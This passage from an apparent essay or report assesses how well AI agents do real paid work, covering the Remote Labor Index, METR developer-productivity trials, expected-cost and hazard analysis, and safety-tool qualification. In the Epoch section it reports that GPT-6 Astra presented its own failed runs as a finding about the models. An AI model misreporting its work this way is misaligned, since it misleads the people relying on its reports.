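The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built it from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to The Decoder, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, gives a median of 11.5 hours of human work per project.

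An agent gets the client's brief and files. People then compare what it delivers with the work of the professional who did the job. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

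Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 15.8% on this index. Someone quoting only one of these scores could have described the model as nearly perfect or nearly useless at real work.

Better setups may account for some of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. By July, each agent could work for up to 24 hours on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised its drafts until the second agent approved them or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average project was worth. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same budget would mean about $360 per acceptable result.

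Human judges catch flaws that an automatic grader misses. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and calibrated it on older language models. It ranked newer ones correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%.

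People who inspect a finished project can miss a fault that appears only in use. An agent's web app may look as good as a professional's even if it lets one customer open another's invoice. The automation rate also doesn't distinguish a failure the client would spot immediately from a silent one, or a cheap failure from an expensive one. And 100% may be the wrong standard, because a second freelancer's work wouldn't always match the first one's, and METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches.

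The average covers very different kinds of work. According to Scale AI, the early successes were mostly in generating audio and images, with some reports and data projects, while agents failed at complex editing and at briefs with many precise steps. Success rates were the same or slightly higher on projects that had taken people longer, so a time horizon measured on software tasks can't be used to predict how agents will do on this kind of work.

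### A firm's own evaluation

A firm can avoid many of these problems by testing agents on work it has already done. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the research group Epoch AI tried this with 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Epoch AI scored six models by the standards it applies to employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. Such a report can meet most of its requirements and still be wrong about the main point,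 so a firm should record whether it could use the result as well as how many requirements the result met.

In this exercise, Epoch also found that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so it dropped that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it. Hong (2026) tested newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard, although two of them led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

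The firm with the bookkeeping program could design its evaluation like this:

1. Draw 50 jobs at random from those its programmers finished in the past six months, and keep the original wording of each request. If staff choose the jobs, they will tend to pick the memorable ones.
2. Restore the code to its state before each job, and remove the later history so that the agent can't look up the fix.
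3. Run the agent in a copy of the system with the scaffold, permissions and budget it would have at work, and let it ask the clerk questions. Repeat each job several times, since a single run doesn't show consistency.
4. Mix one patch per job with the programmers' own patches, remove the names, and ask reviewers which they would merge. Let the agent revise once after their comments, and record both verdicts.
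5. For each bad patch, estimate what it would have cost in live use, and note whether the agent's closing message disclosed the problem.

Suppose the reviewers would merge 40 of the agent's 50 patches and 45 of the programmers' 50. The agent's merge rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. That rules out a merge rate of 95%, but it isn't enough to show that the agent is worse than the programmers.

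The success rate for each type of job may be more useful than the overall rate. If 15 of the jobs involved tax and the agent failed seven, it succeeded on only 53% of the tax jobs but on 91% of the rest. The firm could then keep the tax work for its programmers and delegate the other jobs with review. It should first check that the difference holds on a new batch of jobs, because with enough categories, one will look bad by chance.

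## The arguments given for delegating

A firm that has tested an agent on the firm's past jobs still has to decide which jobs to hand over. People who favour delegating usually argue that agents make staff more productive, that people make mistakes too, or that an agent costs less even after counting its errors. Each can be a good argument, but it depends on premises that people tend to leave out.

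### Productivity

The argument from productivity runs:

1. People get more done with a model than without one.
2. The extra work is worth having.
3. It is worth more than the extra review and errors cost.
4. So people should delegate to models.

Even premise 1 is hard to test, because people misjudge their own speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

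S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be.

The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. AI actually increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At these rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 143 minutes with it, and the developers would think it had taken 96. Economics experts predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning experts 38%, so both were further off than the developers.

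Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think AI helped little because the developers already knew these large, mature projects so well. They warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, and the models used are also long obsolete.

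People sometimes underestimate the benefit, too. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants estimated their speedup at about 35%, which was less than the actual figure. So a developer's estimate is poor evidence for or against a benefit.

### Why the follow-up trial was hard to interpret

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut the returning developers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out zero effect.

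METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose AI cuts the time needed for 50 tasks by 60% and saves no time on 50 others of the same length, so it saves 30% overall. If developers withhold half the tasks AI helps with from the trial, the measured saving will be only 20%. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took.

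The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The 19% slowdown could therefore be somewhat overstated, even for early 2025 models.

A cleaner trial is now hard to run. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) points out that taking a tool away from randomly chosen engineers who already use it measures the harm of losing it, which may differ from the benefit of having it.

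### More output, and what it is worth

Studies inside companies count output instead of time, and most find gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined randomized experiments on 4,867 developers at three companies. Those who had an older code-suggestion tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. In a non-randomized study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that Microsoft engineers who took up coding agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have.

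*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that merged pull requests per engineer should double within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month. The researchers' main estimate links a 46% increase to AI use. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of 14% to 18% from adopting AI. Those estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero, but the researchers think the methods understate an effect that grows with use.

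The firm also changed how it checked the work. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of merged changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but developers don't revert errors they haven't noticed.

Premise 2 is weaker than premise 1. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The gains shrink at each step from writing code to releasing a product:

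| **What they counted** | **Output after adopting all three kinds of AI tool** |
|---|---|
| **Lines of code** | 17.3 times as much |
| **Commits (recorded sets of changes)** | 2.8 times |
| **Pull requests** | 2.5 times |
| **Projects worked on** | 1.5 times |
| **Releases** | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. With equal weights, for simplicity, one stage looks like this:

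Y = (½X^(−3) + ½L^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here X is the incoming code and L is human effort, such as review, and both start at 1. The exponent reflects an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that human effort and code substitute poorly for each other. If human effort stays fixed, doubling the code would raise the stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

More apps have appeared in app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown. Either the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which. The data also leave out software that firms write for themselves, so they are little help in judging something like the bookkeeping program.

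These results make it risky to infer the value of code from its volume. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which needs evidence if lines of code can grow 17-fold while releases grow by 30%.

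Merged pull requests are an imperfect measure too. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. Hua (2026) followed 297 of these users in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. But about 93% of these developers' pull requests had merged within a week even before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves. A merge mostly showed that the developer was satisfied, so the data are too weak to support the paper's title.

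Workers report smaller gains in the value of their work than in speed. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported a median gain of three times in speed, but between 1.4 and two times in value. For example, someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project barely needed it. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that the evidence for gains is strongest in studies based on perceptions and weaker in those with objective measurements.

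Current agents probably help many developers finish more work, which is a reason to use them. But a count of finished work includes work that is wrong, so a higher count doesn't show that anyone can skip checking the work.

### "People make mistakes too"

A common reply to reports of an agent's errors is that people make mistakes too. The full argument is that a model errs no more often than a person on some job, that equal error rates mean equal risk, and that the firm already accepts this risk from people.

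That people make mistakes too is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection from models. The maintainers in METR's study would have merged only 68% of the human patches they saw. But even when models and people make errors at the same rate, the risks often differ.

An agent may do more work. If clerks handle 300 jobs a month and an agent handles 1,000, and both get 2% wrong, the firm has 20 wrong results instead of six. It also has 700 more finished jobs, which may well be worth the extra errors. The extra errors become a problem when the people who find and correct them can't keep up.

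Errors also differ in how easily people notice them. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots on statistical programming. The agents removed almost all loud failures, in which a script crashes or leaves out results, but only about half of the silent ones.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of jobs, half of those failures are loud, and a reviewer catches every loud failure and 60% of the silent ones. The reviewer therefore misses errors in 2% of jobs. An agent that removes all the loud failures and half the silent ones fails on 2.5% of jobs, and the reviewer misses errors in 1%. The agent cuts the failure rate by three quarters but the rate of missed errors by only half.

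A single system can also repeat one error across every case it handles. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes MIDAS, an algorithm that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, whom it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A caseworker with a mistaken idea of fraud can harm only the people in one caseload. MIDAS was not a language model, but a firm that gives all its cases to one model takes the same kind of risk.

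An average error rate doesn't show this difference. Suppose a firm sends 10,000 invoices a month. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, nearly every month will have between 70 and 130 wrong invoices. If a model instead has a 1% chance each month of misreading a rule that affects every invoice, the average is also 100 a month, but most months will have none and about one in 100 will have 10,000. The mass error may be easier to notice, and one correction may remove its cause, but the firm might not be able to repay 10,000 customers at once. People also make the same errors as each other, as the experiment with 27 student-written programs showed, though usually not on every case.

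Accountability also differs. An employee who makes a serious mistake can explain it, learn from it and lose a job or a licence over it. Nobody can fine a model, and in *Mata v. Avianca* the court fined the lawyers who had relied on one. Defenders of delegation can reply that firms already answer for their employees' mistakes, and that a contract could make a vendor pay for a model's. Such a contract would settle who pays, but the firm would still be relying on a model that, unlike an employee, has no reason to be careful.

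A better comparison would be between a clerk's work after its usual checks and the agent's work after the checks it will actually get. It would also include an estimate of the harm from the errors that remain.

### Expected cost

Suppose a person does a job for $400. A model does it for $10, and someone reviews the result for $80. The model makes an error on 10% of jobs. The reviewer catches 80% of those errors, and a person then redoes those jobs for $400 each.

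Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of errors that review catches, m the share of jobs on which the person leaves an error, and H the harm from an error that nobody catches. The expected costs per job are

person: 400 + mH

model: 90 + 400ec + e(1 − c)H

With the numbers above, redoing the caught errors adds $32 per job, so the model route costs $122 plus 2% of H. If the person leaves an error on 1% of jobs, the model is cheaper as long as

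122 + 0.02H < 400 + 0.01H, that is, H < $27,800.

This favours using the model for a one-cent discrepancy on an invoice and a person for a mistake that could bring the firm a $50,000 penalty.

The answer is uncertain because the firm can only estimate the error rate. If it tested the model on 50 jobs and found five errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 4% to 21%.

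| **Model's error rate** | **Cost before harm from missed errors** | **Jobs with a missed error** | **Model is cheaper if a missed error costs less than** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $103 | 0.8% | Any amount |
| 10% | $122 | 2% | $27,800 |
| 21% | $157 | 4.2% | About $7,600 |

If a missed error costs $10,000, the person route costs $500 per job. The model route costs $322 at an error rate of 10% and $577 at 21%, so either route could be cheaper given the test result. For harms below $7,600, the firm can delegate without a more precise error rate. For larger harms, more testing may save more than it costs. If a test of 500 jobs found 50 errors, the interval would narrow to between 8% and 13%, and even at 13% the model would be cheaper for harms up to about $17,000.

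The cost rises linearly with the error rate, so a firm that cares only about its average cost can use its average estimate of that rate. That average has to include the possibility that the test was misleading. Suppose the firm is 80% sure that the rate is 10%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that its test jobs were unusually easy and the real rate is 40%. The average is then 16%, and the limit drops from $27,800 to about $11,800.

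The catch rate matters just as much. If reviewers catch 60% of errors instead of 80%, the limit is about $9,500. Reviewers who have to hurry may catch even fewer.

The $10 for the model is a realistic amount. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request, excluding the cost of review. Spending per pull request was more than ten times what it had been nine months earlier, so a firm should update its own figure often.

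H is usually the least certain number in the formula. The formula also counts only the harm somebody decides to include. An agency that used it for a system like MIDAS could leave out Russell's bankruptcy, because the agency didn't have to pay for it.

### Who has to show that a system works

The calculation is impossible until someone has measured how often the system fails. Raji and colleagues argue that debates about AI often rest on what they call the functionality assumption, meaning that people skip this step and assume that a product works. People may debate whether a hiring tool is fair, for example, without asking whether it can identify good candidates at all. If it can't, there are no benefits to weigh against the harms.

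To show how products fail, they took 283 cases from a database of over 800 reported incidents and sorted the failures into four groups:

- Some systems attempt an impossible task, such as inferring criminality from a face.
- Some have faults in their design or code, or lack safety features.
- Some work in testing and fail in use, when conditions change or somebody attacks them.
- Some can't do what their sellers say they can.

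These cases date from 2012 to 2021, and people reported them because something went wrong, so they don't show how often AI products fail. Language models work for many tasks today, but the functionality assumption is easier to make about a general model than about a narrow product. If a model can prove theorems, a firm that wants it to apply tax rules still needs separate evidence that it can do so.

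It seems reasonable to ask for that evidence from whoever sells or deploys the system. They choose to use it, profit from it and can run the tests, whereas Russell could do none of this. The demand for evidence has to grow with the possible harm, because requiring proof before every use would block harmless ones, such as having a model choose the colour of a button. Engineers have a procedure for working that out.

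Khlaaf and colleagues adapted this procedure, hazard analysis, from safety-critical engineering to models that write code. A hazard analysis looks systematically for ways a system could cause harm and for the conditions that would lead to each. Applied to the bookkeeping agent, it could go like this:

1. Test what the agent can and can't do. Khlaaf and colleagues start here because engineers understand the failures of machine learning much less well than those of traditional systems.
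2. List the hazards and their conditions. For example, the agent might change issued invoices if it has write access to live data and misreads a complaint.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, and whether the harm would fall mainly on one group of people.
4. Add safeguards against the worst risks, such as read-only access to issued invoices, and then assess the risks again.

The expected-cost formula has a single H, and a hazard analysis helps people decide what to include in it. Someone estimating the cost of a wrong fix in a test environment would probably not have included the loss of the company's live database, which is what happened at PocketOS. Checking which credentials the agent could find might have revealed that risk. Hazard analysis still depends on people imagining what could go wrong, and its probabilities are often guesses.

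### Qualifying the tool or its output

Aircraft and car makers have formal rules about who must show that a software tool works. The aviation standard DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard otherwise demands. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for a particular use. A companion standard, DO-330, sets five levels of qualification, the strictest of which applies to a tool that could insert an error into the most critical flight software.

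Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, developers assess whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely the rest of the process is to catch it. The less likely the process is to catch it, the more evidence the developer needs about the tool.

Qualification applies to one version of a tool, in one configuration, for one use. When an aviation tool changes, its users must analyse the effects and repeat whatever part of the qualification the change could have undermined. A carmaker that cites a tool's good record as evidence can count only the record of the version being qualified.

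This is difficult with language models. When a compiler's developers change one optimisation, they can often work out which checks to repeat. A new model may differ from the old one in billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which behaviour has stayed the same, so the firm would have to repeat every check. The firm may not control when it has to switch models, either. A firm that had qualified only Fable 5 would have had no approved model for 19 days in June. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku and colleagues, 2025) lists safety and certification among the open challenges of using such models to build software for cars, robots and other machines.

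Defenders of delegation reasonably reply that a firm can qualify the output instead of the tool. DO-178C requires tool qualification only when nobody fully verifies the output, and ISO 26262 requires none if the process is very likely to catch the tool's errors. Framatome already qualifies the generated code for its reactors this way, so such a check is practical. With that check, it doesn't matter which model wrote the code or whether the model has changed.

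Under this reply, though, the verifier may now need qualifying, because it could miss an error. The check must also cover everything the standard requires, which a typical test suite or a quick human review doesn't. The model then saves the work of writing the code but not the work of verifying it, and in safety-critical projects verification can be the larger part.

### Contracts and statutes

Legal interpretation has no such verifier. In 2024, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom described asking language models whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue that models can already help courts interpret contracts. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky went further and had Claude write judicial opinions from entire case files. They argue that models have learned from a great deal of ordinary language, can be more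 objective than judges and cost very little.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that this use of models has to bridge two gaps. One is the reliability gap: the models' answers are unstable. When they re-examined their opponents' own examples, small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could change the answer, often enough to alter who would win the case. They compare a judge's single query to a consumer survey with one respondent and improvised questions.

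The epistemic gap is that even a stable answer may not measure what a contract means. A perfectly run survey of people who buy breakfast cereal could produce a precise figure for the temperature of the sun, but it would measure only what those people believe. Similarly, a court could fix the model, the prompt and the sampling temperature, get the same answer every time, and still need a reason to treat that answer as the meaning of the contract.

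The reliability objection may weaken with time, since the examples used models that have been superseded, but the epistemic objection doesn't depend on the model's age. Supporters can again make the comparison with humans and answer that judges disagree with one another too. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that a ruling has authority because a judge has worked from the legal sources to a conclusion and given reasons, while a model can write a persuasive opinion without doing that work.

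Models' success in mathematics this year doesn't settle whether courts should delegate legal reasoning to them. A Lean proof is valid however its author found it, but the legitimacy of a ruling depends partly on how the court reached it.

The objection has less force outside the courtroom. A lawyer who asks whether a tax statute requires rounding on each line of an invoice mainly wants to know how a court would decide. The model's answer is then a prediction, and the firm can test such predictions on disputes that courts decided after the model's training ended. If the model got 90 of 100 right, the lawyer would have an error rate to use in the cost calculation. A judge couldn't use the error rate in the same way, because a judge has to decide the case, and a forecast of what judges usually do is not a legal reason to decide it that way.
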